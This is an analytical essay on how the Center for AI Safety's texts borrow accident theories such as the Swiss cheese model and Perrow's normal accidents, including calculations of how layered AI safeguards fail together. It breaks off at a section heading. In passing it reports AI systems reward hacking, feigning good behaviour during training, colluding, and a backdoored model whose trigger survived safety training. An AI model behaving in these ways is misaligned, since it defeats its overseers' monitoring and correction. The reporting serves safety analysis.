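# Safety-engineering concepts in the Center for AI Safety's account of catastrophic risk

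## The two texts and the accident theories behind them

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the same year its director, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, wrote a long paper with two colleagues on how an AI catastrophe might happen, and in 2024 he published a textbook. Both texts explain the danger partly with ideas from safety engineering, the study of how hazardous systems such as reactors, aircraft and chemical plants fail, and how to make those failures rarer or less harmful.

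Many of the borrowed ideas are accident models, which are general theories of how accidents happen and which features of a machine or an organization make them more likely. Sociologists, psychologists and engineers developed these models for older technologies. Applying them to AI relies on an analogy, whose usefulness depends on how closely a company training an AI system resembles a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier.

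### A paper for everyone and a textbook for students

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (the Overview), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, appeared in June 2023 and was last revised that October. In a footnote to the abstract, they explain that they usually write for empirical AI researchers, but here use imagery, stories and a simplified style because they think the topic matters to everyone. They wanted to gather information on catastrophic risk that was scattered across specialist papers. The Overview outlines possible catastrophes and is not a forecast. The catastrophes differ in likelihood, and some are mutually exclusive, but the paper includes them all because its writers think good risk management starts by asking what could go wrong.

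The textbook is Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which has a copyright date of 2025, though its website gives the year of publication as 2024. It is for upper-level undergraduates and postgraduates. Hendrycks thinks that most people reason about AI risk with unstated conceptual models, and he wants to replace these with "explicit, time-tested models" from engineering, economics, biology and other fields. The first of the book's eight chapters is an informal survey with the same four-part division as the Overview. The fourth chapter, about sixty pages long, is on safety engineering.

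The two texts are written for different audiences, so they cover the accident theories in different depth. The Overview gives most of them a paragraph or less, to support a claim about how catastrophes arise. The textbook spends pages on each of several theories and includes some of the objections.

### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into four sources. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to help make a biological weapon. An AI race is competition that drives companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control to them, though nobody gains from the result. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build them. The last source, rogue AIs, is the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers.

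*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* assigns a type of cause to each source of risk: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal for rogue AIs. It cites a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for these types. Its conclusion calls them "proximate causes", which puts organizational failure on the same level as a terrorist's intention, as something that could cause a catastrophe in its own right.

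*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* separates organizational risk from the AI race by arguing that disasters happen even where competition is weak. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, when the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union had largely died down. The Chernobyl plant was state-run and had no commercial rivals. Neither did the Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, where anthrax spores escaped in 1979 and killed at least 66 people.

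Organizational risk is harder to separate from malicious use. The Overview lists the theft of models among the accidents that a careless AI company might suffer. The short story that illustrates organizational risk ends with terrorists using a company's AI system to break into government networks and steal nuclear and biological secrets. Under the Overview's own scheme, the proximate cause of that disaster is intentional, and the company's weak safety practices give the terrorists their opportunity. The Overview accepts that the four sources of risk can worsen one another. For example, a race might lead a company to spend less on security, which might lead to a leak that puts a dangerous system in the wrong hands. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear how often accidental causes alone would lead to catastrophe.

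In the textbook, Hendrycks maps the four sources of risk onto later chapters and pairs organizational risks with the chapter on safety engineering. He acknowledges in the introduction that the mapping is loose, since many of the frameworks apply to more than one kind of risk. The safety-engineering chapter also covers general tools for measuring risk and the study of rare, extreme events, which are not specific to organizations.

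### What "accident" meant in machine learning

Machine learning researchers had used the word "accident" in a narrower sense for some years before the Overview. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of AI systems. In such an accident, a system built for some task does harm that its designer did not expect. The paper sorts accidents by the point at which the design went wrong, and illustrates them with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

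Sometimes the designer writes the wrong objective. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). In other cases the objective is sound but impractical to check often, so the robot must learn from a few human answers that it may throw away a stray candy wrapper but not a stray phone. In the paper, this problem is called scalable oversight. A robot with the right objective can still do damage while it learns, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet (a failure of safe exploration). Habits that were harmless in an office may also be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem known as distributional shift.

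All five problems involve faults in how a designer, an objective and a training process interact. None involves managers, deadlines or night shifts. Amodei and colleagues also treated reducing accident risk as what the public means by "AI safety". They set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents because, they said, such discussions tend to lack precision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what the existing frameworks had missed. It interprets the "process" in which things go wrong in the 2016 scheme as the "technical AI design" process.

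*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, defined safety more broadly than the 2016 paper, which Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on. It covered four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (steering systems towards human values) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in how people handle the systems, such as cyberattacks). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the later paper's idea of safety as wider, because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

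The 2021 paper also mentions disasters from other industries, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Challenger. It blames the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, on shortcuts that Boeing took to keep pace with its competitors. It even suggests that high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, may one day operate AI systems. But it makes this suggestion in support of a technical argument, that researchers should build the software such operators would need, which would flag unusual events without raising so many false alarms that people ignore them.

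The same paper gives a warning that applies to every later borrowing from safety engineering. Safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to the new problems of software, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected software methods to fail in the same way for machine learning, where behaviour comes from learned numerical weights that people cannot read as they would read a program. One could reply that the warning concerns methods for checking a machine, whereas most accident theories concern the people and institutions around it. The textbook argues roughly this. Hendrycks advises readers not to copy the safety approaches of rockets or power plants, and to start from the general theory of sociotechnical systems, which treats people, organizations and machines as one working system. The reply is reasonable, but it only helps if the general theory does not depend on features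 that reactors have and AI systems lack.

### Safety engineering meets existential risk

The step from scattered examples to a systematic borrowing came a year later. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied safety engineering to existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Both were then writing from universities, Hendrycks from Berkeley and Mazeika from Illinois. They complained that the literature on existential risk from AI relied on "inchoate hazard analysis", and offered it a vocabulary, beginning with an equation:

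Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or things come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can lower its risk by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), being built far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, AI research on alignment reduces the hazard, research on monitoring reduces exposure, research on robustness reduces vulnerability, and research on systemic safety addresses all three.

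They then divide the whole product by the "ability to cope", the capacity to recover after an accident. Recovery from an existential catastrophe is impossible, so the divisor is zero and the risk is infinite. This makes the equation of little use for calculation, because every existential hazard gets the same infinite score, however far-fetched it is, and the scores cannot be used to decide which hazard to tackle first. The equation is useful as a reminder that there is more than one place to intervene against a danger.

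A second measure, nines of reliability, does allow comparisons. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so that 90 per cent reliability is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Suppose that existential catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate. Each extra nine then cuts the chance of catastrophe tenfold and makes the expected lifetime of civilization ten times longer. The later texts set targets that translate easily into this measure. Hendrycks, in the textbook, suggests a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01 per cent per century, which is four nines. The figure in the Overview is 0.001 per cent, or five. Both are illustrations, and neither text derives its number.

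Hendrycks and Mazeika's account of causes is more important for the later texts. They reject the search for a single "root cause" that starts a chain of events, because complex systems contain feedback loops and many interacting influences. They see safety as a property of the whole sociotechnical system that depends on diffuse factors such as staff attitudes, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams and the pressure to produce. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, the organization theorist Todd La Porte and the engineer Nancy Leveson, who all reappear in the Overview. From Leveson's work they adapt a diagram of the many bodies that control a hazardous technology. They also separate the risks of a single AI system from "operational risks", which concern an organization's ability to run one safely. Their examples are alarm fatigue, stolen models, competitive pressure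 and a weak safety culture. This category is the clearest precursor of organizational risk.

It was not yet a source of catastrophe, though. The same paper lists eight speculative hazards and failure modes that contribute to existential risk:

- weaponization
- enfeeblement, or the loss of human skills through dependence on machines
- eroded epistemics, or the decay of a society's ability to reason
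- proxy misspecification, or the pursuit of flawed objectives
- value lock-in
- emergent functionality, or unexpected new abilities
- deception
- power-seeking

None of these is an organizational accident. The closest is a remark under weaponization that an accident in an automated retaliation system could start a major war. In 2022 safety engineering was part of the argument about making systems safer, but by the summer of 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside counted organizational accidents among the four sources of catastrophe.

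### What the two texts borrow, and from whom

The table lists the main borrowings. The third column gives the accident or industry that the CAIS texts connect with each theory.

| Theory | Originator | Accident or industry | The Overview | The textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cheese model | James Reason | None; the textbook's example is infectious disease | Section 4.2, with a diagram but no citation | pp. 194–196 |
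| Normal accident theory | Charles Perrow | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Section 4.1 | pp. 207–208 |
| High-reliability organizations | Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and others | Aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power | Section 4.2 | pp. 208–211 |
| Study of NASA's launch culture | Diane Vaughan | Challenger, 1986 | Section 4.2 | Not cited in the safety-engineering chapter |
| Risk management framework | Jens Rasmussen | None | Section 6, in the phrase "drift into danger" | pp. 211–212 |
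| STAMP, a model of accidents as failures of control | Nancy Leveson | Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Section 4.2, in a diagram and citations, without the name | pp. 212–214 |
| Drift into failure | Sidney Dekker | None | Absent | pp. 214–217 |

The two texts cite their sources unevenly. The Overview's reference list includes Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, an article by La Porte and Consolini, Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, Vaughan's book on Challenger and a conference paper by Rasmussen. The Overview explains the Swiss cheese model in a paragraph and a diagram, but it does not attribute the model to anyone and cites nothing by James Reason, the psychologist who devised it. Hendrycks's textbook does cite a 1990 paper by Reason, but its safety-engineering chapter omits La Porte and Consolini and takes its account of high-reliability organizations from an article by the computer scientist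 Thomas Dietterich.

In the same chapter, Hendrycks cites his 2022 paper with Mazeika for design principles such as redundancy, fail-safes and defence in depth, rather than the engineering literature on which that paper drew. He also relies on a single 2009 article by Leveson and colleagues for the main criticisms of high-reliability theory, the comparison of that theory with Perrow's, and part of the exposition of Leveson's own model. The article's title begins "Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations", so it is hardly a neutral guide to either theory. This does not make the textbook's account wrong, but students learn about both theories largely from critics who propose a rival one.

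The theories also differ in purpose. Some are meant to explain why accidents happen, and others describe what careful organizations do to avoid them. Safety advice can be good without a theory of what causes accidents. In the 2022 paper's example, a seat belt lowers a driver's vulnerability, and it does so whatever caused the collision. But to explain an AI catastrophe, the borrowed ideas would have to include a cause of accidents in AI systems, or in the organizations that build them, and an account of how such an accident could grow until humanity could not recover.

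Hendrycks and colleagues write that malicious use, competition and organizational failure accompany many high-risk technologies, and that only rogue AIs are a danger unique to AI. This raises the question of whether the borrowed accident theories identify a cause of AI catastrophe or only offer ways to manage a risk with another cause.

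## The Swiss cheese model: safety as layers of defence

The Swiss cheese model is the best known of the theories that CAIS borrowed, and the easiest to take as advice to use several safeguards because every safeguard has weaknesses. The psychologist James Reason also wanted to explain where those weaknesses come from.

### From a teapot to a theory of accidents

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model back to a slip Reason made in the early 1970s. He was making tea while his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. The slip interested him because it was not random. He had mixed up two similar tasks that he was doing at the same time. He then collected and classified everyday errors. After the disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger, accident reports began to look beyond operators' mistakes.

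In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall was staying with Reason, and they sketched the first version of the model on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. The idea for the planes came from defence in depth, which means using several different safeguards so that one can stop what another lets through. A nuclear plant, for example, has equipment to cool the reactor and automatic systems that respond when pressure or temperature passes a threshold.

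Only one of Wreathall's planes stood for safeguards, however. The others stood for senior decision-makers, line managers, the conditions of work (such as training and equipment) and the work itself. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air-safety investigation bureau, later suggested the cheese image. Reason adopted it in a 2000 article for doctors and simplified his diagram for them.

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, describes each defence as a slice whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. The defences include alarms, automatic shutdowns, procedures, and people such as pilots and surgeons. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

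Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure. Their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers create, often years before an accident and not always through a bad decision. Some latent conditions provoke errors by leaving staff tired, rushed or short-handed. Others create lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that staff don't trust or procedures they can't follow.

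At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another. An investigation that stopped at these active failures would have missed their history, including the Soviet Union's complete lack of a habit of reporting mishaps, which Reason thinks contributed crucially to the disaster. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which will keep coming until somebody drains the swamp.

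Adding more layers does not fix latent conditions, which can open holes in several layers at once. If a plant halves its maintenance staff, its alarms, pumps and inspections may all get worse together, and a new safeguard that depends on the same tired people will have the same weakness. Reason thought that the higher people stood in an organization, the more latent conditions they could create. He also thought that managers could find and remedy these conditions in advance, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. In 1990 he warned that elaborate defences also make a system opaque to the people who run it.

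### Five slices for an AI company

In the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues present the Swiss cheese model as a principle of safe design and draw it with five slices:

- safety culture
- red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws
- anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour
- information security
- transparency, which makes the workings of a system understandable

In the Center for AI Safety's explanation, the strengths of one layer compensate for the weaknesses of another, so a company does not need any single safeguard to be perfect. The explanation leaves out active failures, latent conditions and the movement of the holes.

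Only some of the five slices are barriers in themselves. Information security can keep a thief from the model, and anomaly detection can catch misbehaviour as it happens. Red teaming finds holes, but it stops nothing unless someone fixes them. Safety culture is even less of a barrier. In Reason's terms, a poor safety culture creates holes in the other four slices, because managers who see safety as box-ticking are likely to hire a weak red team, ignore alerts and put off security work. Showing culture as one slice among five suggests that the others could make up for its absence, which Reason's theory gives grounds to doubt.

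The Overview's short story about weak safety culture is closer to Reason's account than the diagram is. In the story, a company's chief risk officer warns that its defences against misuse are too weak for more capable models. The company releases its next model anyway, and an inexperienced hacker uses it to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that particular kind of help but makes no fundamental improvements. In Reason's terms, it fixes an active failure and leaves the latent conditions in place. Its executives then cite the failed attack as evidence that their procedures work.

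In the textbook, Hendrycks introduces the model with infectious disease. Masks, vaccines and avoiding crowds each have holes, and a person with a weak immune system and a badly fitting mask may still fall ill in a shopping mall. Adding slices or shrinking the holes reduces the risk. He then applies the model to the unexpected abilities that new AI systems sometimes show. A developer can increase the computing power for training in small steps (for example, to three times that of the previous run instead of ten), test for hazardous abilities, release the system to a few users first, and monitor it afterwards. This advice is sensible and more specific than the Overview's, but it too concerns the layers of defence and barely covers the organization that has to maintain them.

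### How much protection three layers give

The textbook also measures the value of a layer in nines of reliability (*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success). Small percentage gains matter more when reliability is already high. In Hendrycks's example, raising the share of a self-driving car's decisions that are right from 50 to 75 per cent doubles the expected time before a mistake, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies that time by ten. The measure ignores the severity of failures, so a game-playing program and a car can both have three nines even though the car is much more dangerous.

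Nines suit layered defences because, when the layers fail independently, their nines add up. If three layers miss a hazard with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the chance that all three miss it is the product of these numbers, and

*k* = −log₁₀(*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃) = *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃

Hendrycks thinks it is often reasonable to assume that a new layer removes about 90 per cent of the remaining risk, which adds one nine of reliability. In his examples, extra training makes a model refuse 90 per cent of harmful requests; an "artificial conscience" keeps it from pursuing its objective in harmful ways 90 per cent of the time; and "AI watchdogs", which monitor the model in use, catch 90 per cent of misconduct. If three such layers are independent, they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the hazards, or 0.1 per cent.

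The multiplication is correct, but the examples do not justify it. The risk "still present" consists of the cases that earlier layers missed, whereas the examples give success rates over all cases. A watchdog that catches nine in ten of all bad actions might catch far fewer of those that got past the training and the conscience, since those are likely to be harder to catch. The layers also guard against different hazards, as the training deals with harmful requests from users and the conscience with harm that the system does in pursuit of its own objective. Their failure rates multiply only where both layers guard against the same hazard.

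The name for the first problem is common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason. Suppose that something defeats all three layers in 2 per cent of cases. It might be a kind of behaviour that was missing from the data behind all three. Suppose also that each layer still misses 10 per cent of cases overall. In the other 98 per cent of cases, each layer must then miss a smaller fraction *m*, where

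0.02 + 0.98*m* = 0.10

so *m* is about 0.0816. If the layers are independent in those cases, the chance that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.05 per cent, some twenty times the earlier figure. The table extends the example to other numbers of layers.

| Number of layers | Share missed, independent layers | Share missed, with the common cause | Nines, independent layers | Nines, with the common cause |
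|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 4 | 1.7 |

With the common cause, the third layer removes about 23 per cent of the remaining risk, not 90 per cent, and the fourth removes almost nothing. Adding more layers can never bring the joint rate below 2 per cent. If engineers halve every layer's overall miss rate to 5 per cent but leave the common cause alone, the joint rate falls only from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent. If they follow Reason's advice about swamps and halve the common cause instead, leaving the layers as they were, it falls to about 1.07 per cent.

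The developer would have to test the layers together to find the problem, because each layer on its own misses 10 per cent of cases with or without the common cause. Out of 1,000 hazardous cases, about one should get past three independent layers, and about twenty should get past three with the common cause. Even these figures assume that hazards arrive at random, which doesn't describe well an attacker or AI system that looks for the holes.

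Hendrycks and colleagues call for safeguards with different strengths and weaknesses, which is the standard protection against failures that share a cause. They also mention "correlated failures" in passing, as one way a seemingly harmless error can lead to catastrophe. But they do not relate this to the Swiss cheese diagram, and the textbook's arithmetic does not account for such failures.

### Is the model out of date?

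Hendrycks also discusses two other tools, the bow tie diagram and the fault tree. A bow tie diagram puts an accident at its centre, with measures to prevent it on the left and measures to limit the damage on the right. For a rock climber's fall, chalk on the hands belongs on the left and a cushioned floor on the right. The *Titanic* had watertight compartments to prevent it from sinking, but too few lifeboats for the people on board if it did. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its possible causes. Either a mechanical or an electrical fault can stop a water pump, whereas a fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat together. A fault tree can show a common cause as one event that feeds several branches, but only if the analyst has thought of it.

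After explaining all three tools, Hendrycks writes that safety engineers largely consider them "overly simplistic and outdated", though he allows that they can be useful in some systems. This criticism fits poorly with the Overview, which a year earlier had presented the Swiss cheese model to a much wider audience as its main picture of safe design. As in his 2022 paper with Mazeika, he objects to tracing a chain of events back to a root cause, usually a broken part or a human error.

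He gives three reasons why this fails for complex systems. Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, as with a Mars lander that NASA lost in 1999. Causes can also form feedback loops. Software that ranks advertisements by clicks will put a popular one at the top, where it gets even more clicks. And general conditions can matter more than particular events. If guests keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, a bigger room will prevent more spills than talking to the clumsy guests.

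Hendrycks criticizes the Swiss cheese model for neglecting underlying conditions, which is a strange objection because Reason's latent conditions cover exactly that. Hendrycks left them out of his own account of the model a few pages earlier. Reason also thought that investigators should ask how and why the defences failed after an accident, not who blundered.

Safety researchers with theories of their own make similar complaints. Nancy Leveson calls the model a reinvention of the domino theory that H. W. Heinrich published in 1931, in which each factor in an accident knocks over the next. Sidney Dekker places it in a tradition of simple, linear cause and effect that he traces to Newton and Descartes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, rejects both criticisms. He was hardly neutral, since he was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, but his main argument is a matter of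 logic. The fall of the first domino in a row is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's model, by contrast, a hole in one slice does not open a hole in the next slice, which will normally stop the accident. Each failure is a necessary cause, meaning the accident would not have happened without it, but none is sufficient alone. Hopkins adds that Reason's fuller diagrams trace errors back to the workplace and the organization, and that they allow for accidents without front-line error, such as the two space shuttle disasters, to which the crews' actions contributed nothing.

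This seems right about Reason, but it helps the CAIS texts less, because they use the simplified picture that his critics attack. Hopkins concedes, for instance, that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says that this is not the model's fault. Reason can say the same because latent conditions explain why barriers fail together, whereas the textbook's 90 per cent rule includes no such explanation.

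Larouzee and Le Coze make a related defence. As far as they know, critics target only the 2000 version of the model. A 1995 version, which never caught on, had two-way arrows for feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks, which is close to Leveson's own theory. Larouzee and Le Coze also suspect that money plays a part in the dispute, since Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting business and their rivals had alternatives to sell. *Hot cheese*, a paper on patient safety, responds to the charge that Reason's picture is too simple and static by trying to save the metaphor with a more realistic version. Although the picture is static, Reason always said that the holes move.

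Reason's replies were more modest than his defenders'. In 2006 he agreed that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. In 2008 he wrote that he still considered it systemic, but that practical usefulness mattered more than finding the one right view of accidents. Its usefulness is also open to some doubt. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey by Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the model. Only about half read the arrow through the cheese correctly, and only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most saw that mending a hole would improve safety, but few chose to add a barrier.

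The concession that nothing could refute the model matters more for CAIS than it did for Reason. Almost anything can count as a hole, including the design decision behind the lost Mars lander, so the model fits every accident in a system that has defences. This matters little when the model serves as a checklist for hospitals or AI companies, but a model that fits every accident cannot show that organizational failure is a distinct source of AI catastrophe. The model assumes that a hazard already exists and describes how it gets past the defences.

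### Whether AI safeguards fail together

AI developers have nevertheless adopted the layered approach. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. The usual argument for it is that no single method is good enough. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". That is a good reason not to rely on one method, but whether several are enough depends on how often they fail together.

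Dung and Mai show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance is still 10 per cent, and a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time would be safer than all ten.

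They then compare seven techniques for aligning AI systems, checking each against seven conditions in which it might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. A variant uses ratings from another AI system. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. By Dung and Mai's reckoning, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

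- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to feign good behaviour
- training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

The techniques with different weaknesses tend to make AI less capable or to be untried. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals, is the only one of the seven that avoids the last of these conditions. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it. Dung and Mai also see promise in combining two other methods, which have largely different weaknesses. In one, AI systems debate each other before a human judge. In the other, engineers adjust the patterns inside a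 model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. However, in 2025 they knew of no leading model that had been trained through debate.

If they are right, a company that chooses safeguards by price will tend to choose ones that fail together. Reason would have called that choice a latent condition. Managers make it long before any accident, and it may look reasonable at the time. In the Swiss cheese model, it puts a hole in the same place in several slices.

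The evidence for shared weaknesses is still thin. Dung and Mai judged each technique by argument and did not measure how often any two fail together. Some of their judgements are also unsettled. In their summary table, they list one technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which are closer than training methods to the slices in the Overview's diagram. Anomaly detection and information security may well fail for different reasons from human feedback, which is why Dung and Mai think such measures are promising.

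One cited experiment does show several layers failing together. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied a model with a hidden flaw that made it misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in its instructions. Three standard safety-training methods, applied together, did not remove the flaw. All three work by training the model further, so they may not have been very independent. A developer that relies on several layers needs to know how many hazards get past all of them at once, which cannot be calculated from the success rate of each layer alone.

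## Normal accident theory: why some accidents are to be expected

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain systems will sooner or later fail badly, however well people run them, because of the way their parts affect one another. Companies usually respond to holes in their defences by adding another defence, which Perrow thought could create new kinds of accident in some technologies. Of the theories that CAIS borrowed, his comes closest to describing a cause of catastrophe that good management could not remove.

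### Complexity and coupling

*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article Perrow wrote after the turn of the century, starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups, which handle most single failures. Occasionally, though, two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators, and if failures also spread quickly, it can bring down the whole system. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. He considers such accidents normal because the possibility of one is an inescapable part of the system, even though they are rare.

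The theory rests on two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so trouble in the later stage can spread back to the earlier one. On an assembly line, where Perrow calls the interactions linear, a breakdown in the middle has no surprising effect on one near the end. Feedback loops and instruments that show a system's state only indirectly make it more complex.

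Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack or time to intervene. The steps of a tightly coupled process must follow a fixed order and cannot wait, and the only buffers are the ones designers built in. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a teacher falls ill, somebody else can take the class, and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Since a system can have either property without the other, Perrow arranged industries on a chart with four quarters. These are some of his examples:

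| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

Only the systems at the top right are especially prone to system accidents. Dams can fail disastrously, but people can understand what has gone wrong, even if they can't stop it. Perrow classes such disasters as component-failure accidents, which begin with a broken part or an error. He thinks they are preventable and far more common than system accidents.

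The remedies for tight coupling and complexity conflict. Events in a tightly coupled system move fast, and only the people at the top can see the whole system, so it needs central control. But if the system is also complex, operators need local discretion, because only those close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organization to provide both at once. Most of the risky systems he studied erred towards central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. Canada's reactors, for example, reportedly tolerated errors better than American ones but were much less efficient.

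### What happened at Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators carried less heat away from the reactor, and the pressure in its cooling system rose. A relief valve opened as designed, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of their two lines blocked the water. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

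Perrow counts four failures: the pumps, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. He thinks the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, they made a reactor that was losing water look as if it had too much. The operators judged the amount of water from the level in one tank, the pressurizer, and that level was rising. They had been trained not to let the system fill completely, so within five minutes they cut the emergency flow of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Soon afterwards the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. Its level kept rising while the reactor emptied, and by Perrow's account more than half of the core melted.

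Hendrycks and colleagues also illustrate the theory with a yellow maintenance tag, which they say hid the lights that would have shown the operators that a critical emergency valve was closed. The tag is a poor example because it hid a single failure, whereas the false impression of a full reactor came from several failures interacting, which is what Perrow wanted to explain. The tag also covered only one of two lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They opened the valves after eight minutes, and the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

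The accident is also a better example of complexity than of tight coupling. The machinery reacted within seconds, but the operators then had more than two hours to stop the leak by closing one backup valve. They did not understand what was happening. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off early on, with no way to pick out the important ones, and that the printer recording them fell more than an hour behind.

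The Commission's findings also suggest that the accident was preventable. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also interfered with the emergency flow of water. That plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so no serious harm followed. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at another utility also raised the problem, but nobody passed the lesson on to the companies that ran the plants.

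Other investigators had blamed the operators. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency cooling on, but thought this did not explain its fundamental causes. Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents*, writing "The system caused the accident, not the operators", which *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes as typical of his view. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers what it calls a complementary interpretation, that years of improvised workarounds had become standard practice and left the operators unprepared.

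Perrow wrote that people at all levels of the company running the plant seemed not to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. One accident at a carelessly run plant cannot show that carefully run plants will eventually have accidents too.

### When a safeguard adds to the danger

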